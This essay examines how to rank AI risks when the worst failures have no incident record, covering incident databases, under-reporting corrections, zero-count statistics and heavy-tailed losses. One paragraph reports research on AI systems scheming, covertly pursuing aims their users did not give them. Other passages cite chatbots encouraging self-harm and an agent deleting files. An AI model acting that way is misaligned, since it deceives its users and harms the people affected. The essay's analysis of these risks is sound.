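# Prioritizing AI risks when the worst failures have no incident record

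## Two ways to decide which AI risks come first

Prioritizing AI risks means choosing which possible harms from artificial intelligence (AI) to work on first, because no organisation has the staff and money to work on all of them. Fraud and scams dominate the public records of harm involving AI. But the 272 experts who took part in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated dangerous capabilities, meaning skills in an AI system that could enable mass harm, as the most severe risk, with competitive dynamics second and weapons and cyberattacks third.

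Regulators have to decide where to send inspectors, laboratories which tests to run before releasing a model, and funders how to divide a fixed sum among grants. The MIT survey alone covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped to produce, names prioritising among such diverse risks as a key challenge for policymakers. One way to rank the risks is to go by what has already happened, and the other is to estimate what could happen, including events without precedent. Seismologists, insurers and hurricane modellers have had to combine the two for decades, because the worst earthquake or storm a region can suffer is often missing from its records.

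### Terms

Much of the vocabulary for this comparison comes from insurance and disaster research. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event that implicates an AI system in actual harm and that someone has recorded | A caller with a cloned voice tricks a pensioner out of her savings, and a newspaper reports it |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a late safeguard | An AI agent begins to delete a hospital's patient files, and a technician happens to notice |
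| Unprecedented event | A kind of failure, or a size of failure, that appears in no record of past incidents | One faulty model update stops thousands of hospitals on the same day |
| Base rate | How often a kind of event has happened per year, or per unit of exposure, in a chosen record | 100 voice-cloning frauds a year in one country's police files |
| Base-rate triage | Ordering risks for attention only by how often, and how badly, they have already caused harm | A regulator puts its investigators on fraud because fraud accounts for most of the losses in its files |
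| Hazard | The process that can cause damage | A storm, or a model that criminals misuse |
| Exposure | The people, property or systems that a hazard could reach, and how many there are | 5,000 hospitals that run on the same model |
| Vulnerability | The share of the exposure lost at a given strength of the hazard | A one-day outage destroys the records of 2 percent of those hospitals |
| Expected annual loss | The yearly frequency of each possible event times its loss, added over all events | 100 frauds a year at $10,000 each, plus a $500 million outage once in 50 years: $1 million + $10 million = $11 million |
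| Heavy tail | A distribution of losses in which a few very large events make up much of the total | Over 50 years, 5,000 frauds cost $50 million and a single outage costs $500 million |

Some of these words are defined differently elsewhere. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, Perset and Aranda (2024) use "AI incident" only for actual harm and "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is therefore an AI hazard in OECD usage, whereas in disaster research a hazard is the damaging process itself. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, count near harm as an incident. So does the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which also notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Because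 the same averted accident can be an incident in one catalogue and a hazard in another, comparing their totals requires first separating out the near misses. The MIT researchers include exposure in their definition of "vulnerability", while Bengio and colleagues use the word in the computer-security sense of a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

### The case for documented harm

People who put documented harm first start from the victims. A journalist or a court can check that someone lost savings to a cloned voice, or that someone's face appears in fabricated pornography. Such harm is also neglected. Bengio and colleagues find ample documentation of AI-made scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. An agency that acts against recurring harm can also see whether the number of cases falls. Scenarios can't be checked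 this way. Anyone can write a worse one, and funders have no basis for deciding where to stop, so the money may go to whoever tells the most frightening story while people with real losses wait.

Aviation is the favourite precedent for learning from incidents. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) partly credits the industry's habit of examining its own failures. The database applies the same idea to AI, cataloguing incidents to make similar ones less likely. The precedent suits failures that recur. Airliners change slowly, crashes have common causes, and no single crash has been large enough to stop the industry from learning from it, but these conditions may not hold for AI.

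Some people who take catastrophe seriously share the complaint about speculation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on catastrophic AI risk and finds it mostly qualitative. Scenarios have grown more sophisticated, but they are hard to use for setting priorities because there are few methods for giving them probabilities or comparing their importance.

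Incident records have weaknesses too. The editors of the AI Incident Database collect public allegations and do not adjudicate every claim, so a claim that could be checked may not have been. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a tracker that draws on news reports and probably catches only a subset of events. The rules for what counts as an incident are a more serious problem for ranking. When researchers showed that slight changes to a street sign could fool a machine-learning algorithm, the database's editors did not count it as an incident, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. They file such cases separately as "issues". That rule is sensible for a catalogue of harm, but a funder who ranks by incidents alone in effect gives a score of zero to every harm that has not yet happened, however likely it is.

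### The case for unprecedented catastrophe

People who put unprecedented catastrophe first answer that waiting for a record means waiting for the event that the work was supposed to prevent. Even widespread fraud leaves a society able to investigate and respond, but an engineered pandemic might not, and then the record would come too late to be of use. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying mistake the "Lucretius problem", essayist Nassim Taleb's name for the tendency to believe that nothing worse can happen than the worst thing already seen. On this view, AI makes the mistake more dangerous than usual because each new generation of systems can do things that the systems behind past losses could not.

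Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) answer the charge that speculation has no limit by pointing to an institution that already imposes one. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the Treasury each year describes an attack that has never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and asks insurers what it would cost them. Carpenter and colleagues propose the same for AI and expect the discipline of underwriting to reduce the weight given to the least plausible scenarios. The Treasury exercise is only half an answer, because it covers the loss an attack would cause but not how likely the attack is, and expected annual loss depends on both. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues go further and want underwriters to estimate the probability of each scenario too.

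Both camps could accept expected annual loss as a yardstick. *Dark Speculation* starts from the standard insurance version of it. If N(t) events happen by time t, and event number i costs Z_i, the total loss is

X(t) = Z_1 + Z_2 + … + Z_N(t)

and, so long as the size of a loss does not depend on how many events occur, the average yearly loss is the average number of events per year times the average cost of one. The trouble lies in the inputs. Carpenter and colleagues observe that nobody can specify how the costs are distributed without knowing something about what could go wrong.

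The two methods rank the hypothetical frauds and outage in the table differently. After ten years, a regulator's files hold 1,000 frauds and, most likely, no outage, so base-rate triage puts fraud first. Expected annual loss puts the outage first, at $10 million a year against $1 million for fraud. If the outage came once in 1,000 years instead of once in 50, its expected loss would drop to $500,000 a year and fraud would rank first again. The order changes at once in 500 years. The regulator cannot tell from the files which frequency is right, because the chance of seeing no outage in ten years is about 82 percent if outages come once in 50 years and 99 percent if they come once in 1,000. So the dispute is more about whether anyone can estimate such a frequency well enough to base spending on it than about whether catastrophe matters.

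### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may adopt and entrench measures that prove needless or even harmful. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may expose people to irreversible harm.

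The delay is partly scientific, because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do, and tests before release are a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. It is also partly because companies disclose only some of what they know about what went into a model and what went wrong in internal tests. Even good evidence may not lead to timely action, since the best systems improve from month to month and major legislation usually takes years.

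The dilemma is harder for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues describe robust empirical evidence of harm from AI-generated media, whereas the evidence on risks from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. Officials must decide how much to spend on preventing fraud, but for AI-assisted biological weapons they must decide whether to spend before anyone has shown that the harm will occur.

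Some developers and officials have already acted without waiting for incidents. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In April 2026, as Carpenter and colleagues recount, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, called major banks to a meeting about the dangers of Claude Mythos, a new model from Anthropic. Counts of past incidents cannot show whether these precautions were proportionate.

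The case for acting early is strong when the possible loss is permanent and its probability is more than negligible, because a legislature can repeal a needless rule but can't undo a pandemic. The case is weaker when the budget is fixed. Staff who spend a year on a scenario that never happens lose that year for work on harms that do happen, and the delay is also irreversible for the people harmed.

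### Three reasons for an empty record

How to handle a risk with no incident record depends on why there is no record. The event may be too rare to have happened yet, new capabilities may have only recently made it possible, or nobody may have imagined it.

Rarity is the most familiar of these. Hospitals, banks and schools increasingly depend on a few AI models, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to every application that relies on it. A very large failure of this sort could be possible for decades before it happened. Analysts can supplement a short record by pooling data from several countries or industries, learning from near misses, or simulating thousands of years of events, as hurricane modellers do. These methods assume that the process behind the events stays roughly the same, or changes in ways that analysts can model.

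That assumption fails for events that have only just become possible. *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, takes up an argument by Holden Karnofsky about biological weapons. Few people have had both the skill to make one and the wish to use it, but an AI system that advises like an expert could give the skill to people who already have the wish. The small number of past attacks would then reflect conditions that no longer hold, and a longer history of few attacks would give even more false reassurance.

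The remedy here is to measure the capability itself. In an uplift study, researchers give one group an AI system and another group only the internet, and compare how far each gets with a task. Such results go out of date quickly. In a 2024 RAND exercise, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, teams played attackers planning a biological attack, and a language model made little appreciable difference. A year later, developers released the models for which they could not rule out such help. This did not demonstrate the danger, but it made the 2024 result a poor basis for decisions about newer systems.

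No one can simulate or test for an event that no one has imagined. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can largely list the ways a system may fail, but Jackson and colleagues argue that this does not hold for general-purpose AI working in open-ended settings. The search for unimagined events can still be systematic. Carpenter and colleagues propose repeated rounds of scenario writing, each identifying new events that underwriters can begin to quantify. Developers also employ red teams, who attack a system to discover how it fails. But Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or limited access.

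Unimagined events cannot be ranked, because nobody can assign them a frequency. A regulator or funder can still reserve part of the budget for defences that would help against many different failures, such as people trained to respond to unfamiliar problems and backup systems for hospitals and power grids.

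## Ranking AI harms from incident records

Base-rate triage needs a catalogue of past harm, and recent studies draw on three public ones. The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020. Contributors send in news articles, academic papers, legal filings and social media posts, and human editors decide what to accept. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, report that most contributors submit an incident because they happened to read about it. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named people had sent 4,932 of them, so the reading habits of a small group shape the catalogue.

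The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also picks its cases individually. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. It takes in groups of news articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (the OECD's term for merely plausible harm) and unrelated news. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and the AIID listed 1,460 incidents, including near misses.

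The AIID's yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022 and reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The report warns that the database keeps revising its totals for past years. There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet. The database held 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), and 1,498 on 10 June 2026. It was growing by about 450 entries a year, though some of the new entries concern older events. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AIID had for all of 2025. The two collect reports differently, so the gap reveals little about how much harm occurred.

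### From reports to a ranking

Turning these files into a ranking takes six steps: collecting reports, merging those about the same event, classifying events by type of risk, scoring their severity, counting or weighting them, and comparing the totals. Choices made in these steps can change the ranking.

Removing duplicates and general articles can change an incident count by an order of magnitude. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm by US users or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. Three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The monitor processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first can create a second entry for the same event. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three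 catalogues and treated later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. They counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed a few months earlier.

A single entry can also stand for many victims. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to families being falsely accused of fraud, and many of their children went into foster care. Editors could file this as one incident or as one for each family, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* discusses this choice without settling it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, counts a whole malware campaign as one record, however many victims it has.

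The AI Incident Tracker, which MIT hosts, automates the later steps for the AIID. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains how the tool uses a language model to summarise each incident and assign it to one of seven risk domains. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of the harm from 0 to 5 in ten categories: injury and death, financial loss, privacy, civil rights, democratic norms, unequal treatment, toxic or malicious content, and damage to property, infrastructure and the environment. For this rating, the model receives only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. Early spot checks suggested that about a fifth of incidents had a rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. MIT now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

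Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026. Its 1,498 incidents fell into these domains:

| Risk domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
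| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the vast majority of the malicious-actor incidents. The tracker labels about half of all incidents as intentional and only 2 percent as occurring before deployment. The most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake videos. A funder who ranks harms by number of incidents would therefore start with fraud.

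Weighting by severity gives a less stable answer. Giudici and colleagues computed a score that rises with the severity of a category's incidents. For direct harm, toxic or malicious content came top and environmental damage came last. They also computed an index of how unevenly incidents are spread over the five positive severity levels, combining ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. On this index, environmental damage came top and toxic or malicious content came last.

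The reversal follows from how the index works. If every incident had the same rating, the index would be 0.462. Environmental damage scores 0.461 because nearly every incident in the tracker has the lowest positive rating for it. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not mean greater severity, so the index is a poor guide to which harm is worst. Even with a better index, a 4 for privacy would not be equivalent to a 4 for physical harm, as Mylius acknowledges. Anyone who adds scores across categories has to decide how many privacy breaches are as bad as a death.

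### The strongest case for counting

Despite these difficulties, a critic can check a ranking made from incident records. The MIT tracker stores a short justification for every classification, so anyone who doubts a result can look up the incident and dispute how it was classified. Records also show how systems fail in use, which a laboratory test of the model can easily miss.

The clearest example is *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which a minor was plausibly harmed or faced a credible risk of harm. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor. The study identifies the failure most directly responsible for each incident. The model's own behaviour was the main failure in only 196 incidents (15 percent), although developers usually assess safety by testing the model itself, with benchmarks, red teams and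 content filters. In 779 incidents (59 percent) the main failure was in how people had designed, deployed or governed the product, and in 297 (22 percent) it was misuse. The remaining 59 concerned privacy and data handling.

Individual cases show why better models would not have been enough. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used a commercial app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards for its users could not have protected them. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues call the model's error ordinary and attribute the severity of the incident to the surrounding procedure, which had no human check before the armed response. This evidence gives funders reason to pay for consent checks in image tools and better procedures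 in schools, as well as content filters.

The percentages are provisional. Two coders scored 0.67 for agreement on the type of failure, and researchers usually want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. Still, the gap between 59 and 15 percent is wide enough that disagreement over borderline cases would probably not reverse it.

Making failures public can also reduce them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in US mines became rarer once operators had to include safety records in their reports to investors, and an independent audit of AI systems after which providers reduced the published error gaps. In both cases people could count failures before and after disclosure, which they cannot do for a catastrophe that has never happened.

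### The reporting funnel

Jiao and colleagues found 316 incidents of sexualisation and only 79 of addiction or compulsive use, but they warn against concluding that sexualisation is the bigger problem. Dependence on a chatbot builds up in private and rarely produces an event a journalist could report.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who discloses it, the database must capture the report, and the event must fall within the database's scope.

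Their example of a harm that goes unrecorded is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Rejected applicants see only the refusal and may assume their income was too low. The lender's files might show the pattern, but the lender gains nothing by publishing it, and no applicant can afford to sue. Even if a local newspaper found out, contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) might never see the article. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

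A fatal self-driving car crash easily enters the incident record because a regulator investigates it and reporters cover the investigation. A shocking answer from an American chatbot that spreads on social media also enters easily. Algorithmic bias cases that reach court have a moderate chance of inclusion, as do terrorism-related incidents, which governments may suppress for national security reasons.

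Small differences at each filter become large ones because the probabilities multiply. Suppose fatal crashes and unfair loan refusals were equally common, and a crash had a 90 percent chance of passing each of six filters while a refusal had a 50 percent chance. The database would then contain 53 percent of the crashes and 1.6 percent of the refusals. A ranking by count would make crashes look 34 times as frequent as refusals.

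Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 percent of them. In their general warnings to investors, the companies mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Company filings therefore can't fill the gaps in news-based records, because they omit many of the diffuse harms that journalists also tend to miss.

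Confidentiality keeps other cases out of incident records. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches public posts on the platform X for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its users did not give it. Developers who see such behaviour at work may be unable to share the transcripts, and less technical users may not recognise it. The true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but only AI developers have the monitoring data to show by how much. Published records also depend on who looks for incidents. A single independent research site supplies the largest block of records in *The Agent Incident Registry*.

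These filters probably explain the tracker's figure of 2 percent for incidents before deployment better than laboratory safety does. A failure during a developer's internal test seldom harms an outsider, and the developer has little incentive to publish it. This matters for priorities because the dangerous capabilities that most worried MIT's experts may well show up in internal tests before they harm anyone.

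### Corrections for under-reporting

A rising incident count may mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists pay more attention. Dividing harm by usage separates the first two explanations. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching entries in the AIID rose sixfold, from two for 2024 to 12 for 2025.

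To estimate the actual numbers, they started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to weekly users of all chatbots in the United States, which they estimated at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate that chatbots responded badly about 60 percent of the time until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

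| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

By these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total harm grew. A regulator who saw only the sixfold rise in entries might have concluded that the safeguards were getting worse. The estimates assume that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's share of users was falling. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in their inputs, wider use with lower risk received 59 percent of the weight, no clear trend received 32 percent, and a rise in both use and risk received 10 percent.

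*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, applies the same idea to advanced AI as a whole. Its incident index averages AIID entries, lawsuits and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its usage index averages measures such as user numbers and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. The ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data series.

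The incident index is a weak measure because it mixes harms that occurred with misuse that the companies stopped, for example by banning accounts. Trout and colleagues also point out that the ratio measures neither the absolute level of risk nor how losses are distributed. Elsewhere they describe the worst incidents growing from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. Mishaps per use can fall while the largest possible loss grows, and a funder concerned with heavy tails needs to know about that loss.

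Usage data is also least helpful for the biggest category in the record, because criminals do not disclose how often they try and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for deepfake scams or cyberattacks, and they had only a weak denominator for voice-clone fraud.

Reporting delays distort the most recent figures, because news of an incident can lag the event by days or months. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* corrects for this with nowcasting, a method from epidemiology that estimates the usual delay from past cases and scales up recent counts to match. If 60 percent of incidents normally appear within three months, and the record shows 60 for the latest quarter, the estimate is 100. The method also uses Google search data to distinguish a rise in harm from a burst of public attention. Poor dates limit the method. Allmendinger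 and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents, and used the database's own date for the other 865.

Neither method deals with cases that nobody ever reports. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest putting bounds on them, with an interval that widens as the unreported share grows. In the simplest version, p is a category's share of the recorded incidents and u is the fraction of all incidents that go unreported. The category's true share must then lie between two extremes, one in which none of the unreported incidents belong to it and one in which all of them do:

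(1 − u)p ≤ true share ≤ (1 − u)p + u

Malicious actors account for 38 percent of the incidents in the MIT tracker. If half of all incidents went unreported, their true share could be anywhere from 19 to 69 percent. Even fewer missing incidents could change the order of the categories. System failures would tie with malicious actors if 253 system failures were missing from the record, which would be 14 percent of all incidents. Socioeconomic and environmental harm, the smallest category, would need 543 missing cases, or 27 percent. These are worst cases, and the recorded order may well be right, since much fraud surely goes unreported too. But the record establishes this order only if unreported incidents resemble reported ones, and the funnel gives good reason to doubt that.

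These corrections make a ranking of known harms more accurate, but they cannot add a kind of event that the record lacks. A pandemic that began with AI-assisted biological weapons has a count of zero, which stays zero when divided by usage or scaled up for late reports. The bounds put its share of all incidents between zero and u, which is too imprecise for a funder to rank it.

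## What a record without catastrophes can and cannot show

A count of zero is evidence, because an event that happens often would probably have happened by now. Suppose an AI catastrophe is an event in which an AI system helps kill at least a million people. None happened in the four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That makes a rate of several catastrophes a year hard to believe, but if they happened once every 50 years on average, four years would most likely pass without one.

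### The rule of three

Suppose that catastrophes occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then e^(−λn), which shrinks as the rate rises. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record is the one at which this chance has dropped to 5 percent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the annual rate after n years without a catastrophe. Four such years give a bound of 0.75 a year, or three catastrophes every four years. Ten would lower it to 0.3 a year, and it would take 300 to reach 0.01. If the true rate were 0.75 a year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no catastrophes in four years. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 0.75, because that probability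 also depends on what else is known about the risk.

Doctors use the rule by counting patients instead of years. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it when surgeons were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out only a death rate above 3 percent.

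The same arithmetic makes rare harms from self-driving cars slow to measure. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes a calculation by RAND Corporation researchers that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it kills no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate for human drivers. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has covered 271 million miles without a driver, which would fall just short of the required distance even if nobody had died.

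An upper bound is a worst case, so it is poorly suited to a ranking that uses averages for other risks. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a single best estimate, chosen to minimize the largest expected error. For four years without a catastrophe, it gives 0.1 catastrophes a year, compared with an upper bound of 0.75. They also warn that multiplying several upper bounds together produces a figure far more pessimistic than any one of them.

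Their formula also has a weakness: when the count is zero, the estimate depends only on n, so it keeps falling as years pass without an event, whether or not anything has become safer. In one of their examples, a hospital changes how it treats sepsis and then sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The formula puts the new risk at 0.8 percent, below the national figure of 1 percent, and Quigley and colleagues take this to suggest an improvement. But a hospital that had changed nothing would have had about a 60 percent chance of the same result.

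### Updating an earlier estimate

Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable treatment of zero counts in classical statistics and turned to Bayesian methods. These start with a prior, the analyst's estimate of how plausible each possible rate is before looking at the record. Each year without an event then lowers the plausibility of high rates more than that of low ones.

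A convenient prior for a yearly rate is the gamma distribution, because its two parameters work like an imaginary record of a events in b years. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. Multiplying the density by e^(−λn), the chance of n empty years, gives

λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+n)λ)

This is also a gamma distribution, with a events in b + n years, so the mean estimate falls from a/b to a/(b + n). The table shows how the estimates of two forecasters with very different priors change. Both priors contain half an event, but one spreads it over 50 years and the other over one year.

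| Prior | Initial rate per year | After 4 empty years | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 events in 50 years | 1% | 0.93% | 0.71% | 0.50% |
| 0.5 events in 1 year | 50% | 10% | 2.4% | 0.98% |

Four years without a catastrophe are good evidence against a high rate but almost no evidence against a low one. The chance of four such years is 14 percent at a rate of 0.5 catastrophes a year and 96 percent at a rate of 0.01. Someone who expected a catastrophe within a year or two of ChatGPT's release has to revise that view sharply, but someone who put the rate at 1 percent a year has little to revise. The case for spending money on the risk also hardly changes. If each catastrophe killed a million people, the lower estimate implied 10,000 expected deaths a year at the start and still implies about 9,300.

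The estimated rate depends heavily on the prior, which has to come from somewhere other than the empty record. An analyst who begins by treating all rates as equally plausible will estimate 0.25 catastrophes a year after four years without one. An analyst who begins with the history of wars, famines and epidemics might start near 2 percent a year, the rate that *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives for events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade. The more confident the prior, the less an empty record changes it. A prior equivalent to 5 events in 500 years has a mean of 1 percent a year, and four empty years lower it only to 0.99 percent.

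### Growing exposure

Counting in years assumes that each year brings the same opportunity for disaster, but the use of AI has grown too fast for that to be true. Suppose use doubles every year, so that the first four years contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of use, or 15 in total. The fifth year then contains 16. If risk is proportional to use, the fifth year carries more risk than the first four combined.

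When n in the rule of three counts units of use instead of calendar years, the upper bound is 3/15, or 0.2 catastrophes per unit. That allows for as many as 3.2 catastrophes in the fifth year, compared with 0.75 when n counts calendar years.

A Bayesian estimate changes in the same way. A forecaster whose prior is 0.5 events in 50 units expects 0.01 catastrophes in the first year. After four years without one, the estimate per unit has fallen by 23 percent, to 0.0077. But the fifth year has 16 units, so the forecaster should expect 0.12 catastrophes that year, about twelve times as many as in the first.

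Doubling may understate the growth in use. The usage index that Trout and colleagues built for advanced AI rose more than fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025. At fourfold growth, the fifth year contains three times as much use as the first four together. Safer systems can offset some of this growth, as better chatbot responses to suicidal users did in 2025. But even if use only doubles each year, the risk per use has to halve each year to keep the total risk from rising.

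Total use is a poor measure of exposure for some risks. A million extra requests for recipes do not make a biological attack more likely. Exposure to that risk depends on how many would-be attackers have a sufficiently capable model, and in the early years there may have been none. If the only relevant record is the six months since a new model came out, the rule of three gives an upper bound of six catastrophes a year, which is too high to rule out almost any plausible rate.

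The size of losses can change along with their frequency. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues write that the worst losses may keep getting worse, or that learning may make very bad losses short of the worst more likely. They also note that history would eventually reveal every possible kind of event, but probably not in any finite time. A longer record is therefore of limited use to a funder who has to decide this year.

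### Losses larger than any on record

A biological attack is a different kind of event from the incidents in the databases, but the worst frauds and cyberattacks may be larger versions of familiar ones. In that case, even a record with thousands of entries can leave out a large part of the expected loss.

The Pareto distribution is a common model for such heavy-tailed losses. If L is the smallest loss that counts, the chance that an event causes a loss greater than x is (L/x)^a. The smaller the exponent a, the more of the total loss comes from a few enormous events, and when a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite.

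The typical largest of n events, K, is the size that an event has a 1-in-n chance of exceeding:

(L/K)^a = 1/n, so K = L × n^(1/a)

For a Pareto distribution, events larger than K account for a share (L/K)^(a−1) of the expected loss. Substituting the value of K gives

share of expected loss above the typical maximum = n^(−(a−1)/a)

If 1,000 frauds of at least $10,000 each follow a power law with tail exponent a = 2, the largest will typically be about $316,000, and frauds above that size account for 3 percent of the expected loss. If a is 1.2, the largest will typically be about $3.2 million, and bigger frauds account for 32 percent. In the second case, a regulator who works from the recorded average would miss nearly a third of the expected loss.

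Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, accounts for the role of luck in the size of the largest recorded event, which lowers the two shares slightly, to 2.8 and 29 percent. He also shows that the chance of exceeding the recorded maximum averages about 1 in n, whatever the exponent. In both examples, about one fraud in 1,000 would therefore break the record, but it would be far more expensive when a is 1.2.

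The hidden share shrinks slowly as more events are recorded. With an exponent of 1.2, halving it takes 64 times as many events, and reducing it to 3 percent takes a billion events.

The gap can be large for wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimates the true average death toll by taking the tail into account. When less deadly wars are included, this estimate is almost three times the recorded average. The tail in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* is heavier than in either fraud example, because events that killed 10 percent of humanity were about a tenth as frequent as those that killed 1 percent. If that pattern continued up to the whole population, events that kill more than 10 percent would cause at least as many expected deaths as those that kill between 1 and 10 percent.

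Fraud losses are limited by the amount of money that exists, but a high limit makes little difference. In the example, capping each fraud at $10 billion lowers the hidden share from 32 to 27 percent. The exponent is a bigger source of error, because analysts have to estimate it from the few largest events. The method also extrapolates only to larger events of a known kind. It can use fraud records to estimate the risk of a fraud ten times larger than the worst so far, but not the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic.

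### The anthropic shadow

Extinction poses a further problem because nobody would be left to record it. No species can find its own extinction in its history, however dangerous its planet is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) therefore argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates from past frequencies are too low for events that could have wiped out humanity or its ancestors. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of the possible past that observers can never see.

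Their example is a volcanic super-eruption. It has a chance P = 0.5 of occurring in a period of a million years, and humans have a chance Q = 0.1 of surviving it. Among the histories in which humans are still alive at the end, the share that contains an eruption is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ) = 0.05/0.55 = 1/11

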